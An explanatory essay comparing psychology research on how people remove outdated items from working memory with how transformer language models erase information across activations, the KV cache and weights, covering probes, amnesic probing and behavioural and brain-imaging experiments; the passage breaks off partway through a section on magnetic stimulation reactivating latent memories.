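# How people remove outdated information from working memory, how transformers erase it, and what both leave behind

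## What would it mean for information to be gone from a mind or a network?

Working memory is the small set of items a person keeps ready for current thought and action, such as a phone number they are about to dial or the subtotal in a long sum. Its contents go out of date within seconds, and people can drop an item they no longer need, which psychologists call removal. Information also goes out of date in a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. Users change their minds halfway through a conversation, and developers sometimes want to remove something a finished model learned in training. Old information may stop appearing in answers without being gone, so we need to know where a mind or a network can hold it.

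### Content, context and binding

In *Working Memory and Attention*, Oberauer (2019) finds broad agreement that the term "working memory" refers to the mechanisms and processes that keep the mental representations most needed for a current task available for processing. Theories differ on much else, including whether working memory's limited capacity reflects a limited supply of attention.

In many of these theories, a stored item has three parts, which *The removal of information from working memory* (Lewis-Peacock, Kessler and Oberauer, 2018) sets out: the content, such as a word; the context in which the person met it, such as third place in a list or the left side of a screen; and a temporary binding that links the two. *The Role of Location-Context Binding in Nonspatial Visual Working Memory* illustrates why the binding matters. Someone watches a red, a black and a blue car drive through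 a junction and is then told to follow the first one. Remembering the three colours vividly doesn't help unless one of them is linked to "first".

Bindings seem to fail before contents do. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) reports experiments in which people remembered word lists of varying length and then had to produce one randomly chosen word. People made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly chose another word from the same list and very rarely one from outside it. In two mathematical models of the responses, each with separate parameters for items and bindings, longer lists impaired the bindings but not item memory. *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory* (Cowan, 2022) reanalyses the second experiment, in which a small pool of words recurred from trial to trial, and finds a limit on the words too. Cowan counts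 a word's membership of the current trial as a broad kind of binding, so the two papers disagree partly about what counts as a binding.

Removal can in principle act on any of the three parts. Lewis-Peacock and colleagues define it as the exclusion of information from working memory in the service of a current goal, which distinguishes it from passive decay and from interference by other material. Unbinding cuts only the link between content and context. Suppose word B replaces word A as the first word in a list. If A keeps its link to that position, "first word" is now a cue for both, and A interferes with B. This disruption of newer memories by older ones is called proactive interference. Unbinding A ends the competition, but the person still knows the word, and long-term memory may hold a separate record that A was once on the list.

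### How a transformer processes text

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each position in the text keeps its own running vector, the residual stream. A layer adds to this vector and does not overwrite it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the rule is

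xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where xₗ is the vector after layer l, aₗ is the output of that layer's attention and mₗ is the output of a small network, the MLP, that works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on the internal workings of models, spell out the consequence: the vector at any depth equals the token's initial vector plus everything that attention and MLPs have written since. The architecture has no delete operation. To get rid of something, a later component must write its opposite into the stream so that the two cancel. That is erasure.

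Attention carries information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the current position, the head compares that position's query with the key at every position up to and including its own. The score for each comparison is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. With only two positions, scores of 3 and 2 would give weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Softmax never makes a weight exactly zero, however low the score. The head uses these weights to take a weighted average of the values, and adds a transformed version of that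 average to the residual stream.

A position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so the keys and values of past tokens stay the same as the text grows. Software stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes the vector at the last position as the only state from which the model can produce the next token. A final matrix converts this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Readout is the step in which information inside the system determines the answer.

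All of these matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed during a conversation. They hold much factual knowledge, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the MLPs often retrieve it.

### One changed preference in three places

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they eat gluten-free, and some turns later that they now prefer Mediterranean food. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this change to illustrate an update. Although the two diets are compatible, the example treats the preference as having one value at a time. The paper defines a binding in a model as the pairing of a variable with a value. This is close to the psychologists' usage, with "gluten-free" as the content and "this user's meal preference" as the context. The latest explicit assignment gives the current value. An assistant that answers "gluten-free" when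 asked for the current preference makes an old-value error.

A friend who cooks for this user has to make the same update. The friend should discard the binding between "gluten-free" and what the user eats now, but will still know what the words mean and may well remember that the user once avoided gluten. Keeping that knowledge isn't a failure to update.

In the model, the old value can sit in the activations at the current position, in the cached states of earlier positions, or in the weights. At the current position, where the answer is about to appear, attention may have copied "gluten-free" into the residual stream from an earlier turn. Discarding it here means that a later component cancels the copy, or that attention never fetches it. Each layer computes its keys and values from the stream as it enters that layer, so cancelling the old value in layer 20 doesn't change what the first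 twenty layers have already put in the cache.

The cache holds keys and values for the tokens of "gluten-free" at every layer. Discarding the old value there could mean deleting those entries or ensuring that no later query gives them appreciable weight. Deletion may not remove every trace of the old value, because the model may already have used the entries to process later tokens, including those in which the user announced the change. Humans have no close counterpart to this store. Gong (2026) points out in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* that a language model does not have to squeeze earlier items into a limited space, since the whole sequence remains in its input.

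The weights contain what the model learned in training about gluten, wheat and coeliac disease. A change in one user's diet is no reason to discard that knowledge. The user's preference is in the weights only if a developer trained the model on the conversation. Discarding it would then require unlearning, which changes the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never learned the chosen material.

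Information is therefore gone only from a particular place, and may remain in others. A preference can disappear from a model's activations but remain in its cache, or disappear from both but remain in weights trained on last month's logs.

### Absent, unreachable or unused

Even within one place, three conditions are easy to confuse. The old preference is absent if the state there would be exactly the same whatever the old preference had been. This standard is hard to meet, because any trace of the old preference means it isn't absent.

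Information is unreachable if it has left a trace but an ordinary request does not bring it out. Psychologists call such a memory available but not accessible, a distinction Tulving and Pearlstone drew in 1966. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models for this condition by giving them definitions and asking for the word. Given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21. Yet it picked "unilateralism" from four options whatever their order. When the prompt added that the word began with "u", the model produced it in 20 of 20 samples, compared with none of 20 new samples without the letter. Across all six models, giving the correct first letter raised success on previously failed English words by 50 percentage points over a plain retry, while a wrong letter lowered success below the retry rate.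 Xia and colleagues could not settle whether the letter helps the model retrieve a stored word or narrows a search for any word that fits the definition.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about facts in a model's weights. They count a fact as encoded if the model supplies it more than half the time in at least one of two prompts that reproduce the original Wikipedia passage up to the fact. They count it as known only if the model passes four separate questions, two of which reverse the direction of the fact. By these measures, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without reasoning before the answer. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since a fact has to pass only one test to count as encoded but all four to count as known. But when the models reasoned first, they recovered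 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, which is hard to explain if those facts were missing from the weights.

Information can also be readable at the position where the model produces its answer, yet not be used in that answer. Guo and colleagues examined cases in which models gave an old value and trained a simple decoder on the final-layer vector at the answer position. The decoder assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% in a Qwen model and 82.2% in a Llama model. In the running example, "Mediterranean" would be readable from that vector while the model answers "gluten-free". *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for prompts with many competing variables. On trials where the model answered wrongly, the same kind of decoder recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

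Gong found the condition in the N-back task, which comes from human research. The respondent sees a series of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. The usual mistake is to accept a lure, a letter that matches at the wrong distance. Gong scored 15 models by how often a true match ranks above a lure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At N = 2, the models' responses had a median score of 0.63, while a decoder reading the same models' activations scored 1.00.

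In all of these experiments, the neglected information was the right answer. An overseer has more reason to worry about the opposite case, in which a model answers "Mediterranean" but "gluten-free" can still be read from its internals and can still affect the next shopping list. The distinction between unreachable and unused information is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. Calderon and colleagues suspect that the right prompt would elicit some of the knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals.

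### What a probe shows

The decoders in these experiments are probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. Guo and colleagues' probe multiplies the vector at the answer position by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies softmax to get probabilities for 21 candidate values. They trained it on some dialogues and scored it on others.

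A high score can still mislead, because the probe itself does some learning. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random tag. ELMo could not encode these tags, so any success came from the probe memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a more complex probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The complex probe's score on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, even though it is slightly higher. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, also warns that a score may reveal more about the probe than about the model.

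Guo and colleagues ran a similar control, reassigning the value labels at random. The probability of the "correct" value fell to between 3.2% and 6.4%, close to the 4.8% expected from guessing among 21 values. The original 84.8% therefore reflects something in the model.

Being able to read information from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a clear example from small transformers trained on sequences of brackets. Probes could read three variables from the activations: how deeply the brackets nest, a distance measure, and which open bracket must close next. Removing the parts of the residual stream that the depth and distance probes relied on had almost no effect on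 performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that must close next made performance collapse.

Testing for use, then, takes an intervention. In amnesic probing, researchers take the direction w that a probe relies on and subtract from the activation h its component along that direction:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

After subtracting the information, researchers run the rest of the model and check whether its behaviour changes. If the model performs worse, the information mattered, provided the subtraction did not damage anything else. If nothing changes, the test is inconclusive, because the model may hold a second copy or reach the same answer in another way.

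A failed probe is even weaker evidence. *Excess Separability* (2026) states that a negative result shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point. The result can change at another point. In Gong's models, the information that separated matches from lures was missing at the input, peaked in the middle layers and faded towards the output. A more powerful probe is not a safe solution, because it may construct the property from other features instead of finding it. Neuroscientists have had the same difficulty with people, because an item they cannot decode from brain activity may become decodable again after a cue.

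### What outputs leave open

An overseer who sees only text has less evidence than this. Suppose the assistant answers "Mediterranean" every time. The old preference might be absent, it might be retrievable with a cue that no one has tried, or it might be present in the residual stream without affecting this answer. The transcript would be the same in all three cases. Barez and colleagues make the general point that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent.

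More testing reduces the uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it. Xia and colleagues calculate that when a word is missing from 20 samples, its chance of appearing in any single sample could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. When they gave the models 20 more attempts without a hint, the models produced the missing word for 11.2% of the English failures. Asking the models can't replace testing, because when they were allowed to report that a word was on the tip of the tongue, their reports did not distinguish the words they could recognise from the words they could not.

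Wrong answers are ambiguous too. If the assistant replies "gluten-free", it may have retrieved only the old value, or it may have had both values available and chosen the wrong one. Gong observes that behaviour alone does not show which error occurred in people either. Researchers with access to a model's activations can measure both retrieval and selection on every trial, but a customer or regulator using a chat window sees only the reply.

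## How do we know that people actively remove outdated items?

For most of the history of memory research, psychologists have had little to work with beyond people's answers and how long they took to give them. To infer removal from these, a researcher has to show that an item was in working memory, that it later wasn't, and that the person's current goal caused the change. Lewis-Peacock and colleagues describe two behavioural signs of removal. People should get faster or more accurate with the items they still need, and they should do badly on an unexpected question about an item they no longer needed.

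### An irrelevant list stops slowing people down

People holding a short list in mind take longer to judge whether a word was on it when the list is longer. Oberauer (2001), in *Removing irrelevant information from working memory*, used this slowing to estimate how much people were holding. Young and old adults memorised two lists, and a cue then showed which list the test would cover. About a second after the cue, the length of the irrelevant list no longer affected their response times. Completely removing a three-item list seemed to take one to two seconds.

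People could still use the list they had removed. In a version with two tests per trial, the second test could cover the list that the first cue had marked as irrelevant. People did this without difficulty, and they were again slower when that list was longer. Partly because of this result and partly because of brain recordings, Lewis-Peacock and colleagues distinguish temporary removal, which a person can reverse, from permanent removal, which cuts the item's binding to its context.

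When a cue singles out one item from a list, people afterwards find it easier to take in a second list. Attending to the cued item would not make room for new ones if the rest of the first list still took up space. This makes it less likely that people in the earlier experiment only attended to the relevant list and left the other one in working memory.

### Removal before the replacement arrives

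Ecker, Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2014), in *Working memory updating involves item-specific removal*, studied what happens when a new item replaces an old one. Rey-Mermet, Singh and colleagues (2020) describe the task in full in *Interference control in working memory*. Three letters, digits or words appear in three frames for two seconds. One frame then turns bold and red to signal that a new item will soon replace the one shown there. The new item appears 200 or 1,500 milliseconds later, and the participant presses the space bar once they have updated the set in memory. After an unpredictable number of these updates, about nine on average, they recall the three current items.

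People press the bar sooner after the long warning. To update the set, they have to remove the old item and encode the new one. In 200 milliseconds they can turn their attention to the red frame but not do much else, so the measured time includes both steps. In 1,500 milliseconds they can remove the old item before the new one appears, so the measured time covers little more than encoding. They can't have started encoding early, because they don't know what the new item will be, and the new item can't have pushed out the old one, because it hasn't appeared yet.

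A long warning might also help just by leaving people better prepared, but that doesn't explain a second result that Lewis-Peacock and colleagues point to. People update faster when the new item is identical or similar to the old one, apparently because they can build on what is left of it. This advantage is much smaller when they have had enough time between the cue and the new item, as we would expect if most of the old item were already gone.

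Removing an item takes longer than encoding one. *Working memory is updated by reallocation of resources* (Taylor, Tomić and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates of 500–600 milliseconds for removal and 50–100 milliseconds for encoding. In the experiments by Ecker and colleagues, advance warning about two of the three items saved no more time than warning about one. People may have partially removed both items or fully removed only one. They were fastest when all three items changed, and a warning then helped little, which suggests that they can clear a whole set at once.

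### Asking about items people expected to drop

The most direct test is to ask people for the item they were supposed to remove. But if researchers ask often, people will learn to hold on to everything, so the question has to be rare.

In *Very rapid forgetting*, Muter (1980) gave 24 people 340 trials each. Nearly every trial began with three consonants shown on a screen for one second. On 84% of trials, people had to repeat the letters after a blank interval of 1.5 seconds, and they got all three right 94% of the time. On 2% of trials, they had to recall the letters either at once or after reading words aloud for two, four or eight seconds. After two seconds of reading, they could rarely recall all three. Surprise can't explain this, because they knew from the instructions that such trials would occasionally occur. An earlier experiment gave similar results using counting backwards as the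 distraction and only one test of this kind per person.

The classic studies of short-term forgetting found a much slower decline, with recall falling to about 10% after 18 seconds. In those studies, people expected a test after every distraction. When Muter tested people after a distraction on 92% of trials, forgetting slowed to close to the classic rate.

So people forget the letters faster when they don't expect to need them, but that could happen in several ways. Muter suggested that they might actively dump the letters, or that they might rehearse less while distracted. They might also process the letters differently from the start, well enough to repeat them but not well enough to remember them after an interruption. One participant in the second experiment recalled virtually everything, and later said he had invented meaningful associations for every set of letters. If the others encoded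 the letters more superficially than he did, their rapid forgetting is weaker evidence for removal. When Cunningham and colleagues challenged the finding, Muter pointed out in a reply, also called *Very Rapid Forgetting* (1995), that their participants had expected a test after distraction more than ten times as often as his had, and that their distraction had been much easier. Muter defended the speed of the forgetting but left its cause open.

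In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, which Lewis-Peacock and colleagues review, people memorised two colours before a cue showed which one would probably be tested. The test covered that colour on 95% of trials and the other on 5%. When tested on the other colour 1.5 seconds after the cue, people did barely better than chance. They could not have encoded it less carefully, because they memorised both colours before they knew which one they would need.

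### A forget cue works best straight away

People can drop a word very effectively if they learn right away that they won't need it. Lewis-Peacock and colleagues describe 2018 experiments in which Oberauer showed people six words, three of which they could forget. When a cue followed each word immediately, people recognised the remaining words as quickly and accurately as if they had seen only three. The forget cue worked just as well when it came a second after the word had disappeared, so people must have held the word until then.

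A cue that came after all six words had a weaker effect. If the three unwanted words had formed a separate group from the start, response times fell gradually towards the three-word level over about 1.5 seconds, but accuracy did not improve. If the cue picked out three words at random, Oberauer found no sign of removal. To remove scattered words, a person would have to go through the whole list and keep switching between keeping words and removing them, which may take too much time or effort.

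These experiments measured only how well people remembered the words they kept, so they could not show whether people had failed to remove the random words or had removed them without gaining anything. Dames, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Removing information from working memory with a delay*, separated the two possibilities by occasionally testing the unwanted words too. Participants saw six words one by one in six boxes arranged in a circle. Three boxes then turned orange, one after another, to signal that the participant should forget the word in that box. Sometimes a new word followed, and sometimes nothing did. In the test, participants first chose between a word from the trial and a completely new one, then clicked on the box where the chosen word had appeared. The first choice measures memory for the item, and the second, memory for its binding to a location.

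In the first experiment, 219 people recognised the words they were supposed to forget just as well as the words they kept, but were much worse at placing them in the right box. The second experiment, with 241 people, gave the same result and added trials on which people had to remember all six words. Forgetting three of the six didn't help people remember the other three. The data were 26 times more likely if there was no difference in memory for the words themselves than if there was one, and 10 times more likely for memory of which box each word was in. People can therefore remove a chosen word from a list they have already encoded, in the sense that they lose track of where it was, but this doesn't improve their memory for the words they keep.

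The size of the loss may not be the same for everyone, since the samples included only people who said they had tried to forget. Dames and colleagues excluded 62 people from the first experiment and 37 from the second for misunderstanding the task or not trying to forget.

Grouping seems to matter for pictures too. In *Selective removal of visual working memory items at test*, Zhao, Adekoya and colleagues (2026) had people memorise two or four coloured squares and then tested one location. They tracked how many items people were holding by measuring an electrical signal from the scalp that grows with that number. The signal remained larger for four squares than for two after the test square appeared, although only one remembered colour was now relevant. A location shown at test was apparently not enough to make people drop the other colours, though they had little to gain by doing so with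 the trial nearly over. People did drop untested items that belonged to a different category, such as shapes among colours.

Even immediate removal turns out to be slightly incomplete. Dames, Popov and Oberauer (2026), in *Forget For Now, but Remember Later*, gave 135 people lists of seven words, with a cue after each word to remember or forget it. Participants remembered the words they kept much better than when they had to remember all seven, but somewhat worse than when the list was short from the start. In a later experiment with 269 people, the cue came five seconds after each word. Participants then located the remaining words as well as they did with a short list, but recognised them less well. By this measure, they had removed the unwanted bindings almost perfectly, but the items themselves less completely.

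### What remains of a removed item

The same experiments also tested what people still remember about words they have removed. Dames and colleagues (2026) gave 134 people an unannounced test after twelve trials and 90 seconds of an unrelated task. Participants saw a frame from an earlier trial with three words: the forgotten word that had appeared there, another forgotten word from the same trial, and a new word. They chose one of the two old words 76% of the time, where guessing would give 67%. When they did, they picked the one that belonged in that frame 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They had some memory of which words they had seen, but the test detected no memory of where they had seen them.

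Removal also impairs later memory. People remembered words they had dropped less well in the later test than words they had kept, even when they knew that the test was coming. In the last of the six experiments, 108 people were asked to forget some words for the immediate test but remember them for the later one. They removed these words less thoroughly than people in the earlier experiments had, yet later remembered them no better than words they were allowed to forget for good.

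Because an item and its binding can be lost separately in this way, a test of memory for one may be a poor measure of memory for the other. Dagry and Barrouillet tested whether people remove distracting words that they process between the items of a memory list. They measured free recall of the distractors and how quickly people responded when one reappeared. Lewis-Peacock and colleagues object that both measures show whether someone remembers seeing a word recently, whereas the theory at issue holds that people cut the link between the word and its list position. The objection is fair, but it means that a person can recall a word perfectly well and still count as having removed it.

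Outdated items can still feel familiar, which can cause mistakes. People are slower and less accurate at rejecting a test item from the previous trial's list, which is no longer relevant, than one they haven't seen recently. This recent-negative effect is a form of proactive interference, which can also occur in language models when a prompt overwrites a value. To reject the old item, a person has to work out that its familiarity comes from the wrong trial. The effect shows that something about the item has survived, but not whether it survived in working memory or long-term memory.

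Traces of an outdated item can also speed up responses to an identical one. The advantage of replacing an item with an identical one shrinks after a removal cue but does not disappear. Kessler and Verschooren (2025), in *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings*, found a related benefit in a task where people compare each letter, an X or an O, with the letter in the most recent red frame. A letter in a blue frame matters only for that one comparison. Suppose the last red frame held an X, and an O then appears in two blue frames in a row. If the first O is still in working memory, it should speed up the response to the second. With a one-second pause between letters, people answered such repeats 371 milliseconds faster than they answered "different" to a blue frame that came straight after a red one. With a four-second pause, the difference was 201 milliseconds.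 Kessler and Verschooren noticed this pattern only after the fact, but it appeared again in a second experiment with 39 students, where the differences were 412 and 156 milliseconds. The pattern is consistent with a removal process that takes about a second, but also with unneeded letters fading on their own, so it is not evidence against decay.

Removing an item can also make it harder to bring back. In another of Kessler's experiments, people replaced one item with a second and then had to return to the first. They took longer to do this than to move on to a third item, as if the earlier removal were still in effect.

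### Decay, strengthening and inhibition

Passive decay could look like removal if people rehearsed only the items they needed and let the others fade. The fading would have to be very quick, since unwanted items lose their influence within one or two seconds. Lewis-Peacock and colleagues also judge that most of the evidence is against verbal material decaying over time at all. Visual material may be different. *Rapid forgetting results from competition over time between items* (Pertzov, Manohar and Husain) found that time and competition both matter. Several items progressively degrade one another, but a single item can stay in memory with high fidelity. If decay explained the benefit of the immediate forget cues, that benefit should grow with the time before the next word, but Dames and colleagues (2026) note that it does not depend on this interval.

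Lewis-Peacock and colleagues also propose an experiment to distinguish the two accounts. People would read a list, be told whether to remember or forget it, and then either rest or do a distracting task before reading a second list. If memories decay without rehearsal, distraction should weaken a list that people are trying to remember and so improve memory for the second list. If people have to remove a list actively, distraction should interfere with removing a list they are trying to forget and so worsen memory for the second list.

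A second possibility is that people strengthen the relevant items and leave the others alone. The others would then become harder to retrieve because they compete with stronger items. *Does forgetting benefit remembering in working memory?* raises this problem for studies in which people are told to forget part of a set, since participants may treat that instruction as one to prioritise the rest. Lewis-Peacock and colleagues reply that strengthening one item would not free capacity for a second list. They add that if every new item had to be stronger than the one it replaced, memories would have to keep getting stronger throughout a person's life.

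In *Forget Me if You Can*, Sasin, Morey and Nieuwenstein (2017) had participants memorise a single object, then cued them to remember or forget it. In a visual search that followed, a distractor resembling the object was less likely to capture their attention after the forget cue than after the remember cue. Stronger competing memories can't explain this difference, because participants had nothing else to remember. However, the remember cue could have produced it by strengthening memory for the object.

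In 2022, Dames and Oberauer found evidence that a remember cue rapidly strengthens a word while another process weakens every word in working memory. The words that people wanted to forget gradually disappeared because nothing offset the weakening. On this account, removal is still selective and still serves the person's goal, but no process has to single out the unwanted word. This is a weaker claim than saying that a process finds an outdated item and unbinds it, and the experiments with immediate forget cues do not clearly favour the stronger claim.

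Removal might also be one use of a general ability to suppress distractions. Rey-Mermet and colleagues tested this with 110 students, who did the updating task with letters, digits and words, along with standard tests of inhibition, such as counting the digits in "33" while ignoring their value. People who benefited from a longer warning in one updating task tended to benefit in the others, which suggests a common ability. This ability was unrelated to performance on any of the inhibition tests. But the inhibition tests did not measure one common ability, so the study is stronger evidence against a link between removal and these particular tests than against a link between removal and inhibition in general.

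### Where the freed capacity goes

Many theories treat working memory as a limited resource that people divide among items. The less of this resource an item receives, the less precisely people remember it. Outdated items might therefore fade as new items take their share, without a separate process that unbinds them.

Taylor and colleagues tested how completely the resource moves. Twelve people memorised the colours of three discs. On some trials, a disc of a new colour then replaced one of them. Participants later reported a remembered colour on a colour wheel. If they had fully removed the old colour, they should be as precise as people holding three colours, and otherwise only as precise as people holding four. The results were ambiguous when all trials were included. On ten of the 288 trials that tested a replaced disc (3.5%), participants made an old-value error, meaning that they reported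 the colour that was there before. With those trials excluded, they were as precise as when they held three colours and clearly more precise than when they held four.

The ten trials changed the conclusion. On most trials people moved the resource efficiently to the new colour, and on a few they did not update at all. When all three discs changed, old-value errors rose to 6%, and the remaining answers fell between full and failed reallocation. If slow removal caused the errors, giving people more time should have made them rarer. In a third experiment, Taylor and colleagues instead found none after one second, 5.6% after two seconds and 6.9% after four. They suspect that participants sometimes failed to take in the new colours and so had only the old ones to report.

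Reallocation to new items fits the updating experiments, but it does not as readily explain why the words that people already held did not benefit in the experiments of Dames and colleagues (2024). If the resource adds strength to a memory, people should be able to transfer it from an unwanted word to the others. Dames and colleagues consider a different kind of resource, a fixed number of units that each take an independent, noisy sample of an item while it is visible. More units give a more precise memory because they provide more samples. Once the words have gone from the screen, a freed unit can only copy what another unit already holds, which adds no precision, just as duplicating a response does not make a survey more accurate. When a new word appears, the freed unit can sample it.

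Interference theories explain the same result through imperfect unbinding. To unbind a word from its location, a person has to bring both back to mind together. Immediately after encoding, both are still active, so the person can exactly reverse the binding they have just formed. Later they have to retrieve the word from memory, and if they retrieve it inaccurately, they may damage the bindings of words they want to keep and leave part of the unwanted binding in place.

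The two theories make different predictions about several replacements. If people can pass on the whole resource, they should remember six words equally well whether or not they have replaced some of them. If removal leaves residues, these should interfere with both the new words and the unchanged ones. In the second experiment of Dames and colleagues (2024), people who replaced three of six words remembered the set less well than people who replaced none, and replacement seemed to impair memory for the unchanged words more than for the new ones. This favours the interference theory, though updating may impair memory for other reasons that a resource theory could accommodate.

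## What happens in the brain to an item that has been removed?

Behavioural experiments can show that an item no longer affects people's answers, but not what happened to it. Brain recordings provide a third sign of removal, since activity that carried the item should stop carrying it. Classifiers can use brain scans or recordings from scalp electrodes to roughly identify what kind of thing a person is holding in mind. Lewis-Peacock and colleagues review studies in which a cue marked some items as irrelevant and classifiers soon stopped detecting them. When a second cue made those items relevant again, their activity patterns returned. The items must have been stored in the meantime in a form that the classifiers could not detect.

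### Silencing the content or cutting the binding

Because of results like these, Lewis-Peacock and colleagues propose that temporary and permanent removal act on different parts of a memory. In temporary removal, a person turns their attention away from an item, and the neurons that represent its content become inactive. The item's binding survives, so someone who has set aside the second word on a list can still use "second" to retrieve it. Permanent removal breaks the binding. The kind of removal depends on whether the person might need the item again. Lewis-Peacock and colleagues suggest that people permanently remove a word they drop right after reading it, but only temporarily remove a list they set aside as a group.

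Dagry and Barrouillet set out to test how the computer model SOB-CS treats distracting words. The model shows how a mind might undo a binding. It represents words and list positions as patterns of activity. To store a word, it strengthens the connections between the word's pattern and the pattern for the current position, a process called Hebbian learning. It does the same for the distractors between list items, whether or not they will be needed. Once it has finished with a distractor, it reverses the process through Hebbian antilearning, which gradually weakens the connections between the distractor and its position.

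Antilearning requires both the word and its position to be active, so a person who removed items this way would have to attend to the unwanted item, whereas temporary removal only requires withdrawing attention. In 2018, Lewis-Peacock and colleagues knew of no evidence that people attend to an item in order to remove it. They also noted that immediate forget cues seem to work much faster than removal in SOB-CS, which takes one to two seconds per distractor.

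In one prominent theory, inhibition lowers the item's own activation, sometimes below its resting level, which makes the item harder to retrieve with any cue. Unbinding, by contrast, makes it harder to retrieve only from the context it was bound to.

### Hard to decode but still interfering

Kim, Smolker and colleagues (2020), in *Changes to information in working memory depend on distinct removal operations*, compared several ways of getting rid of a thought. They scanned 50 people's brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. On each trial, participants saw a famous face, a fruit or a scene for 2.76 seconds. They then saw, for the same length of time, an instruction to keep the picture in mind, replace it with another named item, suppress that particular thought, or clear their mind of all thoughts.

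One set of classifiers learned to identify which of four instructions a person was following. Their average score across the instructions was 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They could also distinguish suppressing from clearing, although both should leave the mind empty. When Kim and colleagues trained classifiers on some participants and tested them on others, accuracy was about 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. People seem to carry out each instruction in a broadly similar way.

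Kim and colleagues tracked the picture itself by first recording the brain's response to each one in a separate task, where the same participants rated how much they liked every picture. They trained classifiers on these scans, then used them to measure how strongly brain activity after each instruction reflected the picture's category, such as "face". A second analysis compared the activity patterns for individual pictures.

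By both measures, replacing a picture reduced its presence most, clearing reduced it less, and suppressing reduced it least. A replaced picture's category began to fade, compared with a maintained picture's, within 1.4 seconds of the instruction. A suppressed picture's category took more than four seconds to fade measurably, but the pattern for the individual picture weakened within about three seconds. Kim and colleagues could not tell whether suppression affects details before categories or whether their two measures differed in sensitivity.

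Kim and colleagues also measured proactive interference by examining how well the brain took in the next picture. Their measure, encoding fidelity, was the similarity between the brain's activity pattern for that picture and its pattern for the same picture in the rating task. If a face remains in working memory, it should interfere more with another face than with an apple, because the two faces share more features. After people had maintained a picture, replaced it or cleared their mind, fidelity was indeed lower for a new picture from the same category than for one from a different category. After they had suppressed a picture, this interference was gone, even though the earlier results alone would make suppression look like the least successful way to remove a thought.

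Decodability can therefore be a misleading measure of removal. A replaced picture was the hardest to decode but still interfered with the next one, while a suppressed picture remained fairly easy to decode but did not interfere. Kim and colleagues conclude that their classifiers mainly tracked attention. People who replace a picture attend to something else and leave the old picture intact. People who suppress it may have to keep attending to it to target it, much as antilearning requires. In another fMRI study that Lewis-Peacock and colleagues review, people later forgot incompletely removed items more often than completely removed ones, which also suggests that a partial drop in decodability is a poor guide to what survives.

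But suppression left something behind. Fidelity after suppression was higher for a new picture from the same category than for one from a different category. If nothing of the suppressed picture had remained, its category should have made no difference. Kim and colleagues speculate that suppression strips away a picture's details but leaves its general category, which helps people take in a similar one. They also conclude that suppression frees capacity, but they tested how well people took in one similar picture, not how many more items people could hold.

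A separate behavioural study with 208 people tested access to the picture itself. Participants saw a face and a scene, applied one of the instructions, and a second later said as fast as they could whether a test picture had been in the pair. They recognised a maintained picture 17 milliseconds faster than its partner, a picture they had been told to replace 9 milliseconds faster, and a suppressed picture 17 milliseconds more slowly. Accuracy was about 95% throughout, so suppression slightly slowed access to a picture but didn't make people forget they had seen it. *Maintenance suppression reduces the accessibility of visual information in working memory* (2024) reported reduced access regardless of how pleasant or unpleasant people generally find the material.

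Other studies have looked for the brain areas that remove items. In the supplement to Kim et al., much of the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate control, was more active when people suppressed a thought than when they cleared their mind. *Neural Systems Underlying the Implementation of Working Memory Removal Operations* (2024) analysed scans from 55 people and identified four brain networks that each represented the operations differently. In *Active removal of information from working memory* (2025), Cruz and Christophel had people hold a single tone or striped pattern in mind until a cue told them to remember or forget it. Information about the cue was spread over many frontal and parietal regions, and Cruz and Christophel doubt that any one patch of cortex does the removing. Such studies can show that a person is trying to forget, but not whether they have succeeded.

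### A magnetic pulse brings an item back

If a temporarily removed item is stored without detectable activity, stimulating the brain might reveal it. Rose, LaRocque and colleagues (2016), in *Reactivation of Latent Working Memories with Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, tried this in four experiments. Participants memorised two items of different kinds, chosen from faces, words and directions of motion. A cue showed which item would be tested first. After that test, a second cue showed which item would be tested next, and both were equally likely. Participants therefore had to keep the uncued item available during the first test, although they didn't need it yet.

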